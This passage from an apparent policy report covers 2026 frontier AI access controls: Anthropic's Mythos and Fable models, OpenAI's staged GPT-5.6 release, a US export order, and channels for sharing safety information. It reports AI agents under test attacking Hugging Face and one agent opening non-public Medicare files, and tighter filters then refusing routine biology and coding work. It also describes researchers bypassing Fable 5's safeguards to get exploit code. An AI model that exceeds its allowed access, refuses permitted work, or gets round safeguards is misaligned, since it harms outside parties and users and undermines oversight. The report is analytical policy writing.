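It is less clear what result allows access to widen. In April Anthropic said that it would offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built such safeguards. A week later it released Fable 5 and described the safeguards as robust enough for general use. The company may have finished the work that week. It had reported extensive testing, including more than 1,000 hours in which outsiders failed to find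 a universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour). But UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic had not published a standard beforehand for judging whether the safeguards were strong enough.

Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement when it upgraded both models on 1 September. Anyone could buy Fable 5.1, but only vetted partners could use Mythos 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

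### OpenAI's staged releases

The US government helped choose the first users of GPT-5.6. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that two White House offices asked OpenAI to begin with a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first such request before an American model's launch. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

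OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to the first customers. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company sent names to officials, who gave feedback. Quartz puts the first group at 20 partners and cites a staff memo in which Sam Altman said the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's public wording in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) was milder, saying only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The company also objected to making such a process permanent, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others. The general release followed on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

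By OpenAI's own standard, GPT-5.6 did not need such strict treatment. The company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls its top level of hacking ability Critical. A model reaches that level if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6 found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI placed it below Critical. Government officials evidently had a lower threshold in mind, but they didn't publish it.

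GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, as the company announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing. On 3 September it gave the model first to organisations in its vetted Daybreak programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of "alpha testers" got its full hacking abilities, Fortune (2026) reports. The short wait annoyed customers, and Altman apologised for it, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. No government request for a limited launch has become public, but the framework under Executive Order 14409 was in place by then and its contents are secret.

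| Model | First users | What the public got | Known role of the US government | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | Nothing | Discussions with Anthropic | About 150 more organisations from 2 June |
| Mythos 5, 9 June | Glasswing partners | Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards | Consulted on access; export order on 12 June | A list of US organisations from 26 June; controls lifted on 30 June |
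| GPT-5.6, 26 June | About 20 partners | Nothing at first | Asked for a limited launch and cleared customers | General release on 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Daybreak organisations | The model without its full hacking abilities | No known request | Paying customers, promised within days |

The public therefore waited 13 days for a model below OpenAI's top threshold while officials cleared its customers, but was promised a more dangerous model within days. These decisions may be consistent, because OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in the meantime, and a dangerous model with good filters may be safer to sell than a weaker one with poor filters. So an outsider can infer fairly little from a model's published score for hacking ability about who will be allowed to use it.

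A few days is also very little time to repair software. Daybreak organisations have a meaningful lead only in the abilities that OpenAI still withholds from everyone else, and only while its safeguards work.

### The order of 12 June

The year's largest dispute over access centred on safeguards. Soon after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of the model's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

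On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick that forbade it to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a Commerce Department licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick cited laws on exports of civilian technology that could serve intelligence purposes, but did not explain why these two models needed the restriction. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* says the order is probably the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than the chips that run them.

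Officials call this kind of document an "is-informed" letter because it privately informs one company that it needs a licence. The Commerce Department can send one quickly, without the formal approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, confirmed to Congress in July that the three departments had not conducted such a review in this case.

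The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States but not Americans. A British engineer working for a bank in New York could not use Fable 5, and neither could Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was switching both models off for everyone. It kept its other models running.

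The Commerce Department restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day, after 19 days off sale.

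According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick's letter refers to Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on procedures for future releases, and report any malicious activity it finds. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's commitments more fully. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic would give officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and its engineers would work alongside government testers. The company also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would help write a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

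Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, so the company also needs to monitor accounts. Anthropic added that the answers that got through might not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

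The stricter filter interrupted ordinary users more often. Some complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions and restricted routine coding, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### What the two sides dispute

The administration and Anthropic agree on the dates and terms of the order, but not on what made it necessary. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites anonymous sources for both sides of the argument about the phone calls.

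| Question | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What did the bypass unlock? | The full hacking abilities of the more advanced model | Routine defensive work that other public models could also do |
| How did the company respond? | It brushed off the first warnings and said that Dario Amodei was at a wellness retreat | Executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and there was no retreat |
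| What did officials ask for? | Repairs, which the company did not take seriously enough | The withdrawal of Fable 5 within 90 minutes, with no details of the problem |
| What was the order based on? | The government's own assessment of the risks | One narrow jailbreak, which officials had described only verbally |

The first question matters most and is the easiest to test. Anthropic gave the same task to several other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took nothing away from an attacker who had read the Amazon report. But this is Anthropic's test of its own product, and officials have not published a competing one.

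Kessler told Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very dangerous model. An outsider would have to see CAISI's findings to know whether that was the case here.

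The conflicting stories about the phone calls may be easier to reconcile. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If his company offered to fix a fault but refused to withdraw the model, both sides could be sincere when the company said it had never refused to fix anything and an official who wanted the model withdrawn that afternoon called the response reckless.

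Some observers suspected that a grudge was behind the order against Anthropic. In March, the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the former Trump adviser Dean Ball, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He also quotes a security researcher who thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are some evidence against a grudge, because OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the government, although they followed a request rather than an order.

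Much of the confusion arose because nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a company withdraws a model. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would have scored very low on the first criterion. The scale suits Anthropic, which has just lost a product over a finding that nobody had scored, and the companies drafting it sell or host the models it would be used to judge. But a government could use the scale too, and would then at least have to say which score it disputed.

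### Volunteering when an export order is available

OpenAI called its limited launch of GPT-5.6 voluntary, but it agreed to the launch less than two weeks after the government had forced its main rival's best models offline. Kessler acknowledged the connection when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

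Critics therefore doubt that the system is "voluntary". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime" (Roytburg and Nolan). A real licensing system would normally publish its criteria and let companies appeal. This one did neither, so a refused customer or developer had no way to challenge the decision. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a similar complaint about the government making policy through private letters.

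There is also evidence that the companies are willing to accept limits. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the market in April without any known order, and gave up sales to do so. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the GPT-5.6 release since before the order against Anthropic. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic supported a legal power for the government to block unsafe releases, provided that the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

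Companies seem to cooperate more fully under the threat of a government order than they would voluntarily. Anthropic apparently declined to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked, but complied within hours when they ordered it to. It accepted new commitments while two of its most valuable products were offline and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Britain is a rough comparison, because UK AISI cannot call on a similar export order against an American company, and Anthropic bypassed the institute with Mythos 5.1. The comparison would be weaker if Washington's secret framework discouraged companies from sharing models abroad.

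The threat works partly because the government can carry it out so easily. The Commerce Department took two models away from users worldwide with one letter and no review by other departments. The lack of outside review also makes mistakes more likely. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the department can withdraw access again when it considers this appropriate.

### Allies and "trusted partners"

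The order came three days before the G7 summit in Évian and barred citizens of the other six member countries, along with everyone else. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that these countries were "quite annoyed and upset" and feared a new era in which the United States would use AI as a weapon against its allies.

Some had only just got access through the June expansion of Project Glasswing, which included organisations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, among others, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were also to get access. After the order, the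 first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. On 1 July the European Commission was still talking to Anthropic about access to Mythos and was relying on OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

At the summit's opening dinner on 15 June, G7 leaders talked with American representatives, mainly Lutnick, about a way round the problem. The proposal would give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, which they could use to strengthen their cyber defences. A source quoted in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* said the partners might be countries or companies.

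If the United States approved France as a country, the French government could presumably pass access on to its hospitals and power stations. If it approved companies one at a time, Washington would decide which French firms were well defended. Executive Order 14409 also uses "trusted partner" to mean the organisations that receive a covered model early, so an ally that hears the term may expect more than the order offers.

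Two days later, at the lunch with the company chiefs, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that shared access was in the "mutual interest" of both sides because their financial systems are interconnected, according to the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National (2026). A flaw in a German bank's software can cost an American bank money. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the executives called for a US-led coalition with binding rules on safety and on access to advanced models. In a joint statement that day, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The partner scheme was still under discussion when the summit closed, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

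Allies object to dependence as well as exclusion. They have long dealt with American controls on chips, but a country can keep using chips it has already received, whereas it can lose access to a hosted model in an afternoon. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, Kerry (2026) compares the cutoff with the aftermath of Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, when Kerry was acting US commerce secretary. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the surveillance programmes did not apply to them, and foreigners concluded that it did apply to them and looked for other suppliers.

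Kerry thinks the order undermined the administration's own plan to spread American AI abroad. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments now intend to work with American technology when possible and otherwise build around it. An American official might reply that allies have few alternatives as good, and several European governments did join Pax Silica while the restrictions were in force. The United Arab Emirates wanted a say in the controls. Its assistant foreign minister, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that trusted partners should help set common standards instead of having them imposed.

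Allies have some bargaining power. The German Marshall Fund's paper points out that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry, so the United States can't run an effective export-control system alone. The paper proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access before they become crises.

### Who benefits from a head start

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards, so the selected defenders' lead would be short. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the best cyber tools. Project Glasswing then had about 200 members, which is about one in a thousand of those who would need the tools if they number 200,000.

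That figure exaggerates the problem for software that everybody shares. The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing them. A hypothetical maintainer with 1,000 reports who can deal with 20 a week would need almost a year to finish. Giving the model to another thousand security teams would mostly produce more reports of the same flaws, so wider access would help only if the new teams also repaired them. For shared software, a small group can do much of the useful work, at least at first.

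Software that only one organisation uses, such as a hospital's booking system or a power company's control software, may contain flaws that no Glasswing partner will ever look for. Operators outside the programme depend on weaker tools until access widens, and they remain exposed if an attacker gets a Mythos-class model first. The programme's repairs may also put them at risk, because attackers can compare software before and after a repair to work out what was wrong. An organisation that installs updates slowly is then vulnerable to a flaw that was previously secret.

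Selection also has commercial effects. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, sell security services and could use Mythos Preview months before most of their competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies have begun to decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A small security firm with an excellent record may be a better defender than a large one, but it is harder for a developer to notice. The later application scheme reduces this unfairness. So does a $35 million fund of credits, announced in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, for groups that help secure open-source software.

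The case for narrow access is strongest when a model can do something that attackers cannot already do with other tools. Mythos Preview probably met that condition in April, when no other model had matched its results. It is much less clear that the bypass of Fable 5 met it, if Anthropic is right about the other models. If attackers can already do the same thing with other tools, a restriction takes the model away from defenders without gaining them any time. Rival models from China, including open-weight ones, further shorten the period in which a restriction is useful.

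The June order was also poorly matched to the danger it addressed. The reported bypass concerned Fable 5, the public version, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted defenders had. More than 100 American and allied security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund. Partners could presumably still use the older Mythos Preview. But the order restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to what someone will do with a model. It excluded a Dutch engineer protecting a power grid, and would have let an American criminal keep access if Anthropic had been able to check passports.

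## What information is shared, and what holds it back?

The export order against Anthropic followed a report by Amazon researchers on weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards. Anyone who finds such a weakness now has to consider how officials might use that information. But if the finder keeps quiet, other developers may leave the same weakness in their own models, and governments will know less about what those models can do.

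The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs the main channel for sharing information between developers. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange that begins before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage. A government may collect incident reports without having anyone who can act on them.

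### Who needs to know, and how soon

| Kind of information | Who needs it | How soon | Harm if it gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Governments; operators of likely targets, such as hospitals | Weeks or months before release | Attackers learn which model to seek out, and rivals learn what is possible |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | The model's developer; others with similar safeguards | Hours or days | Anyone can use the jailbreak until the developer blocks it |
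| Software flaws found by models | Whoever maintains the software, then its users | Days, for serious flaws | Attackers can use the flaw before the repair is ready |
| Attempts to steal or distil a model | Other developers, cloud providers, security agencies | Hours, while the attempt continues | The intruder learns how the developer noticed |
| Incidents | The victim and its government; developers of similar models | At once for the victim | Lawsuits, bad press and imitators |

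People who need a warning often don't need the dangerous details. Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model learns that the model can take over a typical hospital's network. A health ministry needs to know this, and roughly when other models will be able to do the same, so that hospitals can replace their oldest machines first. The ministry doesn't need to see the model's plan of attack.

Jailbreaks are harder to share safely. Another developer usually needs the exact wording to test its own model, but attackers want that wording too. Software flaws have an established routine called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells the maintainer, who prepares a repair before the flaw is made public. It is less clear when publishing a jailbreak becomes safe, because a reworded version may still work after a developer blocks the original.

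### What passes between companies

In July 2023, the founders of the Frontier Model Forum asked it to build a channel for sharing information. Experts and lawyers from its member companies then spent about a year defining what they could share, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All the member companies signed the agreement in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

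The members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They have also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance on requests that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. This is the Forum's assessment of its own work, and it describes no case in which one company's warning led another to fix something. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but the Forum could publish the number of warnings and members' response times without helping an attacker.

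The agreement lets members use what they learn for nine listed purposes, such as evaluating their own models or strengthening their safeguards. If Anthropic shared a jailbreak, Google could try it on Gemini and train Gemini to resist it, but could not use it in an advertisement comparing the two products. The rule is harder to apply to news about abilities, because engineers who hear that a rival's unreleased model can carry out a long cyberattack can't forget that this is possible when they next decide what to train.

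Distillation raises a different problem, because a company that detects bulk questioning can close the accounts, but the customer may go to another developer the next day. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) cites warnings about distillation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic issued within two weeks of one another in February. Meserole, who directs the Forum, told a House subcommittee in June that a distilled copy acquires the original model's abilities without its safeguards, and that clearer legal guidance on the subject would be "especially valuable". A distiller is a customer and often a competitor, so if six companies agree to refuse it service, their agreement may look like an illegal boycott.

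Only the Forum's six members take part so far. The Forum plans to pilot sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring how to include governments. Until other developers are included, a warning about a jailbreak that works on every major model could reach OpenAI through this channel but not xAI or Mistral.

### What passes between companies and governments

Developers tell governments about unreleased models mainly through their testing arrangements with CAISI and UK AISI. The clearest public results are UK AISI's evaluations and the advice that Britain's cybersecurity centre issued alongside one of them. Developers can also brief officials informally on new abilities or early test results.

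Companies want to know what happens to information after they share it. Executive Order 14409 makes the government's early access to covered models subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and "insider-risk". Insider risk matters because a tester who examines one company's unreleased model could be working for a competitor a few months later.

Some information doesn't need a confidential channel. Meserole argues that the hacking abilities of Mythos should not have surprised anyone. In the summer of 2024, an AI agent in a DARPA contest found and repaired a flaw in a widely used database program. The following year, researchers at Berkeley used the leading models of the time to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and Google's agent found about 20. All of this was public, so Meserole blames the surprise on low awareness among policymakers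 and recommends strengthening existing channels instead of creating new ones.

His members would probably prefer that remedy too, since the existing channels are voluntary. But the history he describes is public and easy to check. Officials can use a trend to estimate when an ability will arrive, but they still depend on the developer to tell them that a particular model has it and will go on sale in three weeks.

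### The clearinghouse for software flaws

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Treasury's statements suggest an early emphasis on banks, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

Gold Eagle's software receives reports of flaws, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements then open cases in VINCE, the platform CISA already used for coordinated disclosure, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Removing duplicates can save maintainers a lot of reading. If 40 security teams ran the same model on the same program and each reported the same 25 flaws, the maintainer would otherwise have to read 1,000 reports to find that 975 were repeats.

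The White House said at the launch of Gold Eagle that the clearinghouse was already receiving intelligence on flaws and setting priorities for repairs, according to CyberScoop. That does not show that any flaws had been repaired, and Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that the administration had not specified who would run its daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. Anthropic was expected to take part and had promised officials an early look at some of its threat intelligence.

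A list of serious, unrepaired software flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief, so the question about data is important. Foreign software makers may also worry about the NSA, which the order requires the Treasury to consult. The agency defends American systems but also uses software flaws to spy on other countries. A German company might reasonably ask whether the NSA would learn of a flaw in its software before its customers had the repair.

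Security specialists also doubt that one centre can decide what everyone should repair first. Luta Security points out that a hospital, a bank and a federal agency need to repair flaws in different orders because they depend on different systems. It also counts three private coordination efforts that appeared within about a month: Akrites from the Linux Foundation, Athena from Chainguard, and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat. Gold Eagle overlaps with all of them. A researcher who finds a new flaw may now have to choose among several places to report it, and two centres may send the maintainer the same report.

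Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises about the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, overblown, though they thought it could help organisations decide what to repair first. That seems a fair expectation if companies use it. According to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, its success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find.

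### What passes between governments

The international network of testing institutes began in November 2024 to share research on AI risks and develop common ways of testing advanced models. Its visible work concerns test methods, such as those used in the joint tests of Llama 3.1 described earlier. Institutes can share a test method without revealing any company's secrets, which is probably why they started there. A warning about an unreleased American model would be much harder to pass on, because the institute that tested it has usually promised the developer confidentiality.

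China was not among the founding members. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in May 2026, Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors", and China confirmed plans for a dialogue. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that officials use the dialogue to regularly share how each side tests models and reduces risks, without bargaining over limits. It also suggests that each side might promise to contact the other between meetings if something urgent happens.

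At earlier talks in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts but China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Even if both sides sent technical experts, each would have to decide how much to reveal. A detailed account of how American testers look for dangerous biological knowledge would help Chinese testers, but it would also show which knowledge the Americans consider most dangerous.

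### Why people hold back

Trade secrets are the most familiar obstacle to sharing information, but they are usually manageable. A developer can describe a jailbreak, for example, without revealing how it trained the model. Competition law is harder to manage because some of the information most useful for safety is also commercially useful. Two developers who tell each other that their next models have dangerous abilities and need two more months of work also reveal when to expect competition.

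Meserole asked Congress for guidance on what companies may share under competition law and export controls. Export controls can apply even to conversations between American companies, because many of their engineers are foreign nationals, and showing them controlled technology can count as a deemed export. A company's lawyers may therefore want to know who will be on a call before letting an engineer explain a weakness.

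Classification hinders the flow of information from governments to companies, because officials who spot a weapons secret in a model's answer can't explain it to engineers who lack security clearance. The engineers then have to block a subject without knowing exactly which part of it is dangerous, and they will probably block too much.

A written warning can also become evidence. If a company reports a weakness and someone exploits it seven weeks later, the victim's lawyers will ask what the company did in between. Egan and colleagues describe legal advice against helping the government assess weapons risks, which reflects this kind of concern. Publicity also discourages disclosure, as Anthropic found when it reported behaviour in Claude Opus 4 that its competitors' models also showed.

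Since June, developers have had another reason to be cautious. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order that took Fable 5 off the market, so a company that tells CAISI about a serious weakness is telling the department that can withdraw its product. Officials also have to be careful, because a company can report a weakness in a rival's model out of concern, to get the model withdrawn, or both.

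The Forum recommends that governments keep voluntary sharing separate from formal reporting, so that a company can mention a near miss without triggering a legal duty. This would suit the Forum's members, but aviation provides some support for it. American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The arrangement does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI version would need similar exceptions, or a company could escape the consequences of a disaster by reporting it first.

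### What the 2015 cybersecurity law covers

Congress dealt with several of these problems in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that voluntarily share defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", such as the traces an intruder leaves behind or a description of a security flaw.

| Obstacle | What the 2015 law provides | What it leaves open for AI |
|---|---|---|
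| Liability | Nobody can sue a company for sharing that follows the law's rules | Victims can still sue over the harm itself |
| Competition law | Companies may exchange indicators for cybersecurity purposes | Release dates and general abilities are not indicators |
| Trade secrets | Sharing with the government does not forfeit legal protection | Recipients still learn the information |
| Publicity | Freedom-of-information requests cannot reach what companies share | Leaks, and disclosure by the victim |
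| Fear of an order | Agencies may not use indicators to take action against lawful activity | Whether a jailbreak counts as an indicator |
| Classification | Agencies must have procedures for sharing classified indicators with cleared recipients | Most engineers have no clearance |

The law works well for a stolen password or a flaw in a bank's software, but less well for a model's other dangers. A jailbreak that gets a model to write attack code arguably defeats a security control, so a lawyer could argue that information about it is protected. The case is much weaker for a test result showing that a model can help with a biological weapon, because that has nothing to do with an attack on a computer. Companies may therefore feel freest to share information about hacking and most nervous about sharing information on biology, where governments have knowledge that the companies lack.

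The law is also temporary. It was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods, to 30 September 2026 and then to 11 December. The House of Representatives passed a renewal to 2035, with new definitions covering AI, as part of its annual defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Thirty-five business associations urged congressional leaders on 1 November to keep the renewal in the final text.

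The defence bill had stalled in the Senate over unrelated disputes. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, had also insisted that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). So lawyers had to advise companies on joining Gold Eagle without knowing how long the protections would last. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, which reproduces a law firm's advice to clients, lists liability and confidentiality among the matters to consider before joining.

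### Two disclosures in 2026

OpenAI's agents affected other people's systems in two incidents that summer. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July. In the other incident, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government heard on 10 September.

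| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI connects it to its agents | 20 July, 9 days after it began | August, 44 to 74 days later |
| The victim learns of it | By 16 July, at most 5 days after it began | 10 September, 84 days later |

Hugging Face evidently discovered the attack without OpenAI's help. It had the traces the attackers left, and OpenAI had records of what its agents had been doing. If Hugging Face had been able to send the traces privately to every frontier developer as soon as it found them, each developer could have searched its own records for a match, and OpenAI might have recognised its agents several days earlier.

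The Frontier Model Forum's agreement was a poor fit for this. Hugging Face is not a member, and the agreement's clause on threats covers attacks on AI models, not attacks carried out by them, as happened here. The older cybersecurity channels would probably have worked better, since the 2015 law already lets a victim share such traces with other companies. Many industries do this through information sharing and analysis centres, where members warn one another about attacks. In November 2025, Egan and colleagues recommended that a planned centre for AI include representatives of the AI industry. A centre with both OpenAI and Hugging Face as members could have shortened the four days between the disclosure and the identification.

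Gold Eagle, announced the day after the attack ended, could at most have warned others about any software flaws the agents had used. It was not designed to identify who was behind an attack. CAISI could have asked each developer it works with to check its agents, but only after hearing from Hugging Face. The quickest warning would have come from OpenAI, which was running the agents and could in principle have seen the attack begin.

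The Medicare delay has two parts that call for different remedies. One is the time OpenAI took to learn what its agent had done, which was between 44 and 74 days. No sharing agreement could have shortened this unless the Australians had noticed the access first, because OpenAI couldn't share what it didn't know. Better monitoring of the agent, or a routine search of its records, might have shortened it.

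Another 10 to 40 days passed before the government heard. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to establish which files the agent had opened. The Forum warns that early deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they require a finished analysis. But a first notice can be very short. OpenAI could have told the Australians that one of its agents appeared to have opened certain files on 18 June and that details would follow. Officials could then have checked their own records and decided whether any patients needed to know.

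None of the main AI channels was meant to carry an incident notice from OpenAI to Australia. CAISI and UK AISI work for other governments, the Forum connects companies with one another, and the international network deals mainly with test methods. A direct contact between OpenAI and Australia's cybersecurity authorities would have been enough, ideally with a promise to give notice within a day or two of discovering an incident. A legal duty to report could set the deadline instead. The Paris Call's signatories agreed two months later only to explore a mechanism for such alerts, and Australia was not on the Dutch list of signatories. Notice on the day of discovery would have cut the 84-day delay to between 44 and 74 days. To shorten it further, OpenAI would have had to watch its agents more closely.

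## Can agreements among a few companies keep capabilities from spreading?

OpenAI can watch its own agents more closely, but it can do nothing about a model that another company builds. Every agreement described so far has the same limit, since the signatories can hold back only their own models. An ability stays scarce only until someone outside the agreement has it too. Open-weight models give the best estimate of how long that takes, because anyone with enough computing power can use an ability once an open-weight model has it.

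### How far behind open-weight models are

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. If the best open-weight model on 1 May were only as good as the leading model on 1 January, for example, the lag on 1 May would be four months.

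The measured lag depends heavily on how "clearly" is defined. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older one in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher. Epoch AI also found an average gap of 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months to achieve.

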